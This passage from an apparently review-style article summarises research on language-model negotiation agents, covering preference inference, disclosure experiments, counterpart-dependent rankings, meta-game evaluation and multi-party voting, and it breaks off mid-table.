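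Research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, makes a similar distinction. *Position* (2024), a critique of existing tests, uses "literal" theory of mind for predicting what another agent will do and "functional" theory of mind for responding well to it. It measures functional theory of mind by regret, the reward an agent could have earned with the best response to its partner minus the reward it earned. A negotiator could predict its counterpart perfectly and still have high regret if it responded poorly.

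### What a model can infer from a transcript

In *Mind or Message?*, pairs of agents negotiate a job offer or a supply contract with five issues, each with five possible levels. Both sides can gain by trading concessions on two of the issues. Of the others, one is distributive, one is compatible, and one matters little to either side. Each side's walk-away value is 30% of its maximum. There are only 3,125 possible deals, so the researchers could score them all and find the exact frontier.

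The baseline is the average of all deals that both sides would accept. Two agents could expect this result if they checked only that a deal beat their own minimum and otherwise chose at random.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Missed the best outcome on the compatible issue | 76.6% | 75.2% |

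The agents' deals lost 20.5% of the joint value, only slightly less than a random acceptable deal would lose. Negotiating recovered about 15% of the value that a random choice would have lost. On the other two measures, the agents did no better than chance. The frontier test is strict, since a deal can fail it by being one level off on a single issue. The result on the compatible issue is stronger evidence, because the agents could have gained there without giving anything up.

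Lying explains little of the loss. The researchers told half the pairs to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed the other half to misrepresent them. The honest pairs lost 19.5% of the joint value and the others lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

To test the first step, inference, the researchers had a single model, the reader, answer questions about the finished transcripts. The reader named the counterpart's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It identified the compatible issue 36.9% of the time, and its estimates of the counterpart's walk-away value were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. It was almost as confident when it got the top priority wrong (0.520) as when it got it right (0.537).

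The researchers then gave the reader the same transcript with two different payoff tables for the reader itself. One table matched the counterpart's real priorities and the other reversed them. They described the reader as an outsider with a stake in similar deals, so that its table wouldn't contradict anything in the conversation. The reader named the counterpart's top priority correctly in 66.6% of cases with the matching table and 51.6% with the reversed one. A reader relying only on the transcript would have given the same answer both times.

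Where the evidence was unclear, the reader attributed its own preferences to the counterpart, which psychologists call projection. Other changes had less effect. Rewriting the counterpart's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the counterpart as senior or junior had no effect.

Projection is especially harmful in an integrative game because the parties can trade only where their priorities differ. It leads to the same belief as the fixed-sum error in people. It could also mislead anyone testing a model's social understanding, since a model that projects will look perceptive whenever the two sides want similar things. But projection doesn't explain why agents missed the compatible issue, because the reader identified that issue about equally often with the matching table (34.1%) and the reversed one (35.3%).

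One model answered all 2,880 sets of questions, so the 15-point effect may be peculiar to that model. The effect was similar across the two model families that wrote the transcripts and across the roles they played, but a different model reading the same transcripts might not project as much. The answers also don't directly show what the agents believed as they bargained, because the researchers represented a negotiator's own view by addressing the reader as if it had been the negotiator.

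The same problem affects the comparison behind the paper's title. When the researchers asked the reader model what the counterpart believed about the negotiator's priorities, its answer matched the counterpart's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that agents follow the conversation much better than they follow what the counterpart is thinking. But the reader model supplied both the prediction and the "reported belief" from the same transcript, so some of the match may only show that one model gives consistent answers.

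Better inference went with slightly better deals. In the half of the negotiations where the reader's answers were more accurate, the deals lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% in the other half. They also reached the best outcome on the compatible issue in 26.7% of cases, compared with 18.8%. This weak link may not be causal. When two agents talk openly about their priorities, their transcript is easier to read and their deal may also be better. To test whether knowing a counterpart's preferences improves deals, researchers have to give agents that information before the talks begin.

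### Telling an agent what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* ran this experiment with a car sale. The buyer and seller negotiated ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. The researchers randomly set the weight each side placed on each term. In some conditions, they gave an agent a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice to use it for the agent's own benefit and never to concede something the other side valued without getting something in return.

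Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and negotiated 100 times in each of four conditions. In the table, 0 is a side's walk-away value and 1 is the value of its best possible contract.

| Who received the list | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
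| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing only the seller of the buyer's preferences raised the buyer's payoff by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another open model, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. These results suggest that informed sellers did not benefit from the knowledge, but are weaker evidence that it harmed them.

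The payoffs seem to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, informing the seller leaves Qwen3's buyer no better off, at 0.56 compared with 0.57, because more negotiations failed. The failure rate is noisy, though. When the researchers repeated the condition with no lists in a second experiment, 5% of negotiations failed instead of 13%. With DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate hardly changed, and the buyer still gains when failed negotiations count as zero.

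The researchers hold the informed agents to a very high standard. They argue that a strategic agent would leave its counterpart with barely more than its walk-away value, which in this game is the value of the worst possible contract. An ordinary negotiator would be satisfied with a much smaller gain. But an informed seller could have fallen far short of this standard and still gained something.

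The agents had taken in the information. The researchers used a language model to extract beliefs about the other side from each agent's reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs correctly named one of the seller's five most important terms and the direction the seller preferred. One buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, and cared little about the trade-in or down payment. The answers were in the prompt, so this accuracy isn't evidence of skill at inference, but it does show that the later failure wasn't due to agents overlooking the list.

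### Concessions with nothing in return

To see where the bargaining went wrong, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They calculated two quantities, with every change in an offer on a scale from 0 to 1:

- concession = the sum of max(0, d × change) over the terms the agent mentions when reasoning about its counterpart
- own gain = the average of s × change over the agent's own most important terms

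Here d is +1 if the agent believes the counterpart wants more of a term and −1 if it believes the counterpart wants less. Similarly, s is +1 if the agent itself wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less. In the worked example, if A lowers Q from 5 to 0 because it believes B wants Q low, A's concession is 0.5. If P is the only issue counted as important to A, A's own gain is 0 when it leaves P unchanged and 0.5 when it raises P from 5 to 10 in the same offer.

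When an agent made a concession, its own gain was usually close to zero or negative, whereas an agent that used its knowledge well would have gained something in return. When only one side had a list of the other's preferences, that side tended to get the least for its concessions. Sellers that knew what the buyer wanted seemed to use the list to please the buyer. DeepSeek-R1's buyers were also accommodating, but Qwen3's buyers tended to hold back the things they believed the seller wanted.

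Own gain measures one agent's revision of one offer, so it misses concessions that are repaid later. If A concedes Q now and B gives up P in its next message, A's concession counts as unrewarded. The final contracts suggest that such later repayment was rare. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't recover the loss through a higher price. The average price in those deals was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way.

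In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price anyone proposed and was only weakly related to how much weight the buyer and seller put on price. In an efficient deal those weights would matter, because the side that cared less about price could give way on it in return for something else. The researchers attribute the pattern to anchoring, in which a negotiator adjusts from the first number it sees. They didn't vary the opening price experimentally, so the correlation doesn't prove that it caused the final price.

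### A template for making trades

Agents that forget to ask for something in return might remember if they had to write it down. In a second experiment, the researchers had both agents fill in a template before every offer with a term to concede, a term to demand and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". The table shows the average distance from the Pareto frontier (lower is better) and the proportion of talks that failed.

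| | Qwen3: distance | Qwen3: no deal | DeepSeek-R1: distance | DeepSeek-R1: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lists, no template | 0.084 | 5% | 0.109 | 8% |
| No lists, template | 0.095 | 5% | 0.120 | 7% |
| Both have lists, no template | 0.053 | 13% | 0.074 | 11% |
| Both have lists, template | 0.058 | 20% | 0.066 | 13% |

The template made no clear difference to efficiency with either model. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering to include the accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000. Each side proposed a sensible trade, but the seller's demand canceled what the buyer had just asked for. The template made agents plan a single trade, and neither side had a plan for the whole contract.

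The lists did bring deals closer to the frontier. When both sides had them, the average distance fell by 37% with Qwen3 and 32% with DeepSeek-R1. The researchers emphasise that agents already know enough and fail to act on it, but judging by their own table, ignorance also seems to have hurt both sides. The agents used the extra knowledge to find better contracts, even though the side that had it couldn't use it to its own advantage.

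### When more detail helps and when it hurts

Newer models are better at turning information to their own advantage, sometimes at the expense of the joint result. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in three games, with separate copies of the same model in every role. They compared three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, agents know only their own values. At the highest, they also know the other side's exact values. The middle level, coarse disclosure, depends on the game:

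- In the resource trade, two agents swap goods, and each learns which goods the other values more.
- In price bargaining, the buyer and seller learn only that a profitable price exists.
- In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price without any discussion, and all of them learn the ranking of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs.

The table shows the change from coarse to full disclosure. Bargaining scores are for negotiations of up to six messages and use a version of the Nash product in which an equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. Where the researchers describe a change without giving both figures, the table shows only its direction.

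| Model | Resource trade: share of possible gains | Bargaining: Nash score | Auction: share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% → 90.8% | 0.71 → 0.83 | fell |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% → 88.4% | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9% → 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | fell | rose | 94.6% → 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% → 85.6% | rose | 93.6% → 92.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | fell | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4% → 62.1% |

The resource trade is the integrative game of the three. Suppose A has two units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and two of Y. A values X at 45 and Y at 55, while B values X at 95 and Y at 5. If A swaps both its X for both of B's Y, A gains 20 and B gains 180, and their total of 200 is the maximum possible. Coarse disclosure is enough to point the agents to this swap, because A learns that B prefers X and B learns that A prefers Y.

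If A knows B's exact values, it can also work out that offering one X for two Y would still leave B better off than no deal. This trade gives A 65 and B 85, but the total drops to 150. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain while lowering the total. In markets that gave B more room for this tactic, GPT-6 Sol made an average of 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation under coarse disclosure and 1.50 under full disclosure. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5%.

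Claude Sonnet 5 also made extractive counteroffers, but its agents started from much worse deals. Exact values helped them find better trades, so both sides gained. The same happened with GPT-6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-6 Sol, whose share of the possible gains rose from 68.9% to 79.0%. Exact values therefore seem to help a model find better trades when it can't find the best one from a ranking alone. When it can, they mainly help it claim more of the gains for itself.

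Results from markets with ten resources instead of two, where the trade was harder to find, support this explanation. In these markets, full disclosure led to better final deals than coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to the tenth, GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1 captured 63.8% of the possible gains with coarse disclosure and 80.4% with full disclosure. The tests used only 12 markets, built from six basic designs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. A longer conversation could also partly replace disclosure. Going from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains by 30.6 percentage points when it knew only its own values, but by only 2.8 points with full disclosure.

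In price bargaining, whether full disclosure does harm depends on whether one values joint surplus or an even split. Grok 4.7's Nash score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, but its agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, so its agents created more joint surplus and divided it very unequally. The rules encourage unequal splits because whoever speaks first also makes the last offer, in the fifth message, and the other side can then only accept it or leave with nothing. A first mover that knows its counterpart's limit can therefore demand almost everything. Grok 4.7's sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they spoke first and 17.4% when the buyer did, which is not far from the game-theoretic solution.

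GPT-5.1 also used the deadline. Under full disclosure, 56.7% of its negotiations reached a final offer in the fifth message, compared with 16.7% under coarse disclosure. In 13 of the 17 full-disclosure cases that reached a final offer, the agent demanded more than in its previous proposal.

In the auction, both sides can try to claim the same surplus and end up with none of it. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and a seller's cost is 30. If both can see these numbers, the seller may ask for 70 and the buyer may offer 40. They then don't trade, and the rules don't let them try again. Full disclosure lowered the total gains for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. For the models that lost most, the submitted prices still ranked the buyers and sellers in a nearly perfect order, so the right buyers and sellers were paired but their prices didn't meet.

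These agents used knowledge of the other side far more aggressively than the car sellers did, but the newer models may not be the only reason. The researchers prompted agents in the resource trade to calculate the counterpart's gain from each serious option, then pick the best deal for themselves that the other side would probably accept. The agents also had exact values instead of a rough list, and far fewer terms to consider. The researchers ran all the models at a low reasoning setting, so the results may understate what the models can do with more reasoning.

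### Poor inference or poor use?

*Mind or Message?* points to agents' poor inference of what the other side wants, while *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* points to their poor use of that knowledge. Agents that don't know the other side's preferences need to ask better questions or keep better track of the answers, but asking more questions will achieve little if they already know the preferences and don't act on them.

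The most direct way to tell them apart is to give an agent the missing knowledge and measure how much of its shortfall disappears. Zhang and colleagues did this in their price game, where they knew the scripted counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and bargaining style. They compared an agent that had to infer these facts with one that received the correct probabilities each round, and with one that received the facts themselves. They then divided the gap between the agent and a near-optimal strategy into three parts:

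- inference: the improvement from receiving the correct probabilities
- uncertainty: the further improvement from receiving the facts
- control: what the agent still fails to earn once it has the facts

GPT-4o-mini's gap was almost entirely due to control, since 98% of it remained even when the model knew everything about the counterpart. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1% of its gap, but giving it the facts about the counterpart closed the whole gap and put the model slightly above the benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.6, 18% of the gap was due to inference, 53% to uncertainty and 29% to control.

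The middle part is hard to interpret. An agent may gain from being told the facts because even perfect inference would have left it uncertain, or because it can act on a plain statement but not on a set of probabilities. The second would count as poor use. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but earned only a middling share of the surplus, which also suggests that knowledge wasn't the only constraint. However, an agent that knows its counterpart's limit in a price game has no trade to find, so this test skips the second step of the chain.

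A test with five issues and six parties suggests that the form of the knowledge matters. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, gave GPT-4.1 different ways of estimating the other parties' preferences in a negotiation where only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. In their own method, the language model picks out statements such as "this issue is important to us", and a separate program combines these statements with the parties' offers to update the probability of each possible set of preferences.

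| How all parties estimated preferences | Average squared error | Deals acceptable to all six |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimate | – | 37% |
| Program, from offers only | 189 | 56% |
| Program, from offers and statements | 159 | 62% |
| Language model's own numerical estimates | 163 | 32% |

The errors are in the leading party's estimates. The language model's own estimates were more accurate on average than the program's estimates from offers alone, but they led to much less agreement and even did worse than no explicit estimates. This suggests that accuracy wasn't all that mattered. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their full method did well because its errors were more evenly spread across the other parties. An average error can also hide a serious mistake on the one issue that decides a deal, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 was ignoring good information.

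Agents outside two-party bargaining show the same gap between knowledge and action. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, agents identified a hidden saboteur within a few games, but this helped them reach agreement only when their prompts explained how to use trust scores. *EnactToM* (2026) tests whether agents in a simulated physical environment can coordinate when they know different things. On its hard tasks, seven leading models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about one another's beliefs, but none reliably completed any of the tasks.

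*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers three explanations for this kind of gap. A model may lack the ability, have it but not use it without a reminder, or form the right belief but not connect it to its choice of action. The trust experiment fits the second explanation, since a reminder was enough. The car sale does not fit it well, because those agents had a list of what the other side wanted and a template with instructions to trade on it. They may still have lacked a more basic ability to plan several trades at once.

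In the resource trade, Erdogan and colleagues also had a third copy of a model act as mediator, with instructions to propose the swap that maximised the total. With exact values, all four models they tested came close to the maximum, in the same markets where exact values had made direct negotiation less efficient. These models could find the best trade once they had the numbers and a shared goal. Exact values also left the agents nothing to infer, so the loss in direct negotiation in this simple game came from their competition over the gains.

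A program can also search for trades on the model's behalf. *ASTRA* (2025) uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best option under a set of constraints, to choose the model's offers in multi-issue bargaining. Its agent outperformed the other agents in its tests. Such a program relies on an estimate of what the counterpart wants, so a wrong estimate will lead it to the wrong trade.

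An experiment could separate these diagnoses by giving agents the counterpart's exact preference table, a solver that finds efficient deals, both, or neither. All agents would play the same integrative game against the same scripted counterpart. If poor inference is the main problem, the table alone should bring deals close to the frontier. If agents can't find the trades, the table should help much less without the solver. If they propose good trades but fail to insist on getting something in return, deals should reach the frontier while the agents' own surplus stays low, as happens when A gives up Q for nothing.

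## How results depend on the counterpart

A model's negotiating score depends on the counterparts it plays, but a single score can still be useful. Chess players win less often against stronger opponents, yet a single rating predicts their results fairly well because the order of the players stays much the same. A single score becomes misleading when the order of the models changes with the counterpart, for example when one model outscores another against soft bargainers but scores lower against tough ones.

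### What self-play hides

The simplest test is to let a model negotiate with a copy of itself. In a game with a fixed total, this can't reveal a weak bargainer, because the two copies' shares of any agreed deal always average half the total.

Suppose a model gives in whenever its counterpart refuses three offers in a row. A copy of the model seldom refuses that often, so the two settle near the middle and the weakness doesn't show. But a program that repeats one extreme demand would take almost everything. Game theorists call a strategy exploitable if an opponent that knows it can push its payoff far below what a sound strategy would earn.

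Self-play is more informative about joint value, since two copies of a model can find a good deal or miss one together. The evidence is mixed on whether their joint results are typical. Most of the early chat models in Davidson and colleagues' rental games reached deals more often with other models than with copies of themselves. But *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models from 2024 and early 2025 and found no general difference in efficiency or fairness between same-model and mixed pairs. Its games offer no trades across issues, so they can't show whether copies find such trades more easily than different models do.

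Differences in ability matter more when different models play each other. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models, with up to ten agents dividing items, negotiating a treaty or allocating a public budget. More capable agents raised joint efficiency but also took more from weaker ones, and the shift from fair to exploitative play occurs within the capability range of current frontier models. Self-play would show only the gain in efficiency. The treaty game was more robust to differences in ability than the other two, and giving agents more time to reason did not reliably improve their bargaining.

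Two groups can also earn similar totals by different methods. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), three players trade coloured chips over nine turns, and each player has private values for most of the colours. The 216 human participants and the language models played in separate groups and earned similar totals, although the models traded more conservatively. Statistical agents designed for the task earned the most and made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. We can't infer from the similar totals how people and models would do against each other.

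### The choice of agent as a game

Testing every model against every other gives a table of results, but the evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give each opponent. An empirical meta-game settles this by treating the choice of agent as a game. Each client picks an agent to bargain for them, and the clients' payoffs are the average results those agents get against each other.

Take three imaginary agents that bargain over a surplus of 100. Hard makes extreme demands, Soft gives way easily, and Middle is in between.

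The first step is to estimate the payoffs. Every agent plays every agent many times, including a copy of itself. Each entry in the table is the row agent's average surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| | Against Hard | Against Middle | Against Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 | 60 | 85 |
| Middle | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Soft | 15 | 40 | 50 |

Two Hard agents agree in only 20% of their games. A Hard agent and a Middle agent agree in 80%, and when they do, the Hard agent takes three quarters of the surplus. All other pairs always agree.

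**Step 2: find the equilibrium.** In an equilibrium, no client can gain by switching to another agent. No client should send Soft, because Middle does better against all three opponents. If a proportion h of clients send Hard and the rest send Middle, the two agents earn:

- Hard: 10h + 60(1 − h)
- Middle: 20h + 50(1 − h)

Hard and Middle both average 35 when half of the clients choose Hard. If more clients chose Hard, its users would meet one another more often and earn less than Middle's users.

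**Step 3: judge each agent against the equilibrium.** Soft would earn 27.5 against this mixture, so its regret is 7.5.

In self-play, Middle and Soft would have tied for first with 50, and Hard would have come last with 10. A simple average over the three opponents puts Hard first with 51.7, followed by Middle with 43.3. That average also depends on which agents are entered. If the researchers had entered four copies of Hard instead of one, Middle would have overtaken Hard by 31.7 to 30.8, while the equilibrium payoffs would have stayed the same.

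The equilibrium assumes that clients know the payoffs and can choose only from these agents, so it isn't the right standard for every client. For a company that always negotiates with the same supplier, only the column for that supplier's agent matters.

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine language-model variants, fixed rules and agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents divided items that each side valued differently. The researchers measured regret, total welfare and envy-freeness, meaning that neither party would prefer the other's bundle to its own. They also repeatedly resampled their data to see how much the estimates could vary by chance.

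OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, both now old models, were the least exploitable and also had the best combination of welfare and fairness. The game itself may partly explain why individual success and good social results went together at the top of this ranking. When the parties value items differently, an agent that spots a good exchange has more to claim for itself. In the example above, where the total is fixed, Hard does as well as Middle at equilibrium only by giving up many deals.

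One of the fixed rules, a rigid strategy called Tough, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. A strategy can be a useful test even if no sensible client would use it, because a model that yields to simple stubbornness would also yield to a stubborn person.

### Role and opponent in GLEE

In Shapira and colleagues' benchmark, a model's ranking can depend heavily on the role it plays. The benchmark has three kinds of game. In the first, two players alternate offers to split a sum of money, as in Rubinstein's model. In the second, a seller and a buyer haggle over a price. In the third, a seller who knows a product's quality tries to persuade a buyer to pay a fixed price for it, and profits from the sale even if the product is bad.

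The researchers varied the stakes, the number of rounds, the players' information and whether they could send free-form messages. This produced 1,320 versions of the games, and the 13 models played about 80,000 games. No model played every version against every opponent, so the researchers used linear regression to separate each model's contribution from the conditions it faced. The table gives some of the estimated effects on a player's own payoff, with Gemini 1.5 Flash set to 0 in every column.

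| | Split: moves first | Split: moves second | Price: seller | Price: buyer | Persuasion: seller | Persuasion: buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 12.1 |
| o3-mini | −6.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 24.2 |
| Mistral Large | −1.0 | −1.3 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.9 | −0.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 | −0.1 | 21.0 |
| People | 6.6 | −17.1 | −26.6 | −14.5 | 20.5 | 54.8 |

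In the money-splitting game, o3-mini was by far the worst of the 13 models when moving first but third best when moving second. Mistral Large did poorly in both roles but had the highest estimate as a buyer in the other two games. In the price game, though, most models' estimates are so close that their exact order means little.

The best choice of model also depended on the opponent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest second mover in the splitting game, and the best first mover against it was Mistral Large, which ranked 11th of 13 as a first mover overall. Mistral Large's lead in that matchup may be partly luck, because 13 models were compared and each pair played only about 190 splitting games in each arrangement of roles, spread over hundreds of versions.

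Shapira and colleagues also treated the choice of model as a meta-game. They found these equilibria in which each client always sends the same model:

- Splitting money: Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second.
- Price: Gemini 2.0 Flash sells to Gemini 1.5 Pro, or Llama 3.1 405B sells to Grok 2.
- Persuasion: Gemini 1.5 Pro sells to Mistral Large.

The two sides use different models in every equilibrium. The price game has two equilibria, so a seller can't pick the best model without guessing which model the buyer will use.

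People differed from the models far more than the models differed from one another. The 3,405 human participants, who all played against models, did better than every model at persuasion and worse than every model at haggling. In the splitting game, they were the best first movers and the worst second movers. Shapira and colleagues attribute this pattern to anchoring. When a model opened against a person, its first offer correlated with its final payoff at 0.63, compared with 0.18 when a person opened against a model. But the higher correlation would also appear if many people simply accepted the first offer they received. The results can't show how people would have done against other people.

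### A counterpart made of formulas

Zhang and colleagues used a scripted counterpart in *TERMS-Bench* so that they could separate a model's skill from its opponent's weakness. Besides its hidden limit and urgency, the program has a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. After its opening offer, it sets each new price as follows:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + a small random change

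With λ at 0.25, for example, a selling program that is asking $100 and has a limit of $60 would lower its price to about $90. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raise λ, an aggressive stance lowers it, and the agent's recent concessions can also change it. GPT-5.2 then puts the program's decision into words but can't change the price.

The researchers created six families of counterpart by changing how strongly the program reacts to the agent and how much its messages reveal.

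| Family | What mainly drives its prices | Its messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its hidden limit, urgency and stance | Informative |
| Taciturn | The same as Candid | Muted |
| Expressive | The agent's recent behaviour | Informative |
| Strategic | The same as Expressive | Muted |
| Stochastic | A noisier version of the formula | Weak clues |
| Adversarial | Hardball tactics, usually with an aggressive stance | Pressure |

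Each model played the same 1,800 games, with the same hidden limits and random draws. GLM-5.1 earned 76.8% of what the best possible strategy would have earned, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 earned 66.6%. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, earned 22.2%, less than a rule that gave up 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

All 13 models earned less from counterparts whose messages gave clues to their stance than from counterparts that followed the same pricing rules but revealed little. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically clear for nine models. An agent that used information well would never lose by receiving more of it. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle.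 Most models earned least from the adversarial family of counterparts, while random noise did them little harm.

Over ten rounds of talks, the frontier models' estimates of their counterpart's limit, urgency and stance stayed about as inaccurate as they were at the start, or got worse.

*TERMS-Bench* also provides the best evidence for a stable bargaining style. Zhang and colleagues identified five types from the paths of the models' offers. Some models opened high and held firm, some opened high and conceded, and some stayed near the middle. The other two types tended to accept or refuse. No model changed type from one family to another. The overall ranking changed little when the researchers replaced the artificial prices with those of real Amazon products (rank correlation of 0.90 across 11 models).

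This stability is consistent with GLEE's changing rankings, because the six families are versions of a single program. Its rules for setting and accepting prices use the agent's offers and the round number but not its words, so persuasion doesn't help. The program also doesn't search for an agent's weaknesses, as a determined opponent would. *TERMS-Bench* therefore supports a single ranking for one kind of price negotiation, in which the counterpart sometimes changes its manner but can't be persuaded.

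### Language models against other negotiating programs

Engineers built automated negotiators long before language models existed, and a client could use one of those instead. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) compares them with language models in a simulated freight market, where shippers hire carriers to move goods. Every shipper bargains with every carrier at once, for up to 12 turns, and a matching procedure then decides which agreed deals go ahead. Shippers prefer the cheapest deal they reached and carriers prefer the highest-priced, so an agent can agree a good price and still lose the business to a rival.

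The researchers began with nine programs that weren't language models: two sets of hand-written rules, a search method, two optimisers, two programs trained to imitate an optimiser, and two trained by reinforcement learning. All nine competed on both sides of the market.

The ranking depended on how many rivals each side had. One reinforcement learner was the best carrier when carriers were scarce, with an average margin of $142 above the route's reference price. When shippers were scarce, it ranked fifth, its margin fell to $41, and it won business in only 16% of negotiations. It had trained in one-on-one negotiations, where no competitor could undercut it if it held out for a high price.

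The simplest rule-based program lost more money than any other carrier in the balanced market, yet it had the second-highest average profit as a shipper. Most of the differences between shippers were small enough to be due to chance, so its rank as a shipper is less certain than its losses as a carrier.

The researchers then tested nine language models in a smaller market, for 40 simulated days in each role. Each model competed with three programs on its own side: one that followed the simplest rules, an optimiser and an imitator. Against the optimiser and the imitator, the models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better. Against the program with the simplest rules, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and the other four were inconclusive.

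These were open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all far behind today's best. The strongest, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged a profit of $1,264 as a shipper, more than any of the three programs, though the lead could be due to chance. But the models' age can't fully explain such defeats, because Sajja and colleagues' simple program also did better than Claude Opus 5 and other recent models when conditions were unpredictable.

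Some features of the test also put the language models at a disadvantage. The agents could only name a price, accept or reject, so the models couldn't use their command of language. DeepSeek-R1 70B won business on 2.5% of days because its replies took about 92 seconds on the researchers' computer, over the 90-second limit. The prompts also allowed carriers to go as low as 7.5% below the reference price, although any price below the reference left a carrier worse off than having no business. Eight of the nine models lost money on average as carriers, perhaps in part because they treated every permitted price as acceptable.

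The scoring also distorted the wins. An agent that made no deals scored zero, which beat the simplest rules' average loss of $61 as a carrier in this market. Of the four models that beat those rules, only Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B did so by reaching better deals, while the other two won largely by failing to make any.

### More than two parties

When several parties negotiate, a deal needs the support of enough of them to pass, so each negotiator's result depends on the whole group. The best-known test of this kind is a six-party exercise about a building project, which Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2024. The parties make proposals for 24 rounds, and then the leading party makes a final one. In the basic game, 12 of the 720 possible deals meet all six parties' minimums, and 55 meet a looser standard that lets one party without a veto fall short. GPT-4 reached a deal that met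 the looser standard in 81% of games and one that met all six minimums in 33%.

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with other models. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 raised the two figures to 90% and 65%. But the order of the models changed from game to game. Mistral Small met the looser standard in 80% of basic games, and GPT-4o mini in 55%. In another game with different payoffs, Mistral Small never met it, while GPT-4o mini again met it in 55% of runs. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but a reversal that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

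The researchers also tried 16 versions of the prompt, each with a different combination of planning aids. GPT-4o mini's success rate by the looser standard ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5 72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. By the stricter standard, which requires satisfying all six parties, Qwen never did better than GPT-4o mini with any prompt. Over all the prompts, it met that standard in fewer than 2% of runs, compared with about 8% for GPT-4o mini. Qwen was better at getting enough parties to agree, but its deals usually left one party unsatisfied.

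Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support using the benchmark for objective comparisons between models. That conclusion is fair if a user reports only one game, one prompt and one measure. But the large and consistent gaps, such as Qwen's lead by the looser standard in the basic game, are still some evidence of differences between models.

The voting rule can matter as much as the model. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a plan to put to a vote, and everyone received a fallback payoff if it failed. GPT-4.1 played 12 games where interests conflicted, each under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 plans passed, and each of the 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. When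 the vote had to be unanimous, only two of 24 plans passed, and both helped everyone.

Unanimity protected the groups from bad deals, but it didn't lead the proposer to offer good ones. In a further experiment, Qwen3-Next-80B played 60 games that each had two plans benefiting all three groups. This is one of them:

| Plan | Proposer | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
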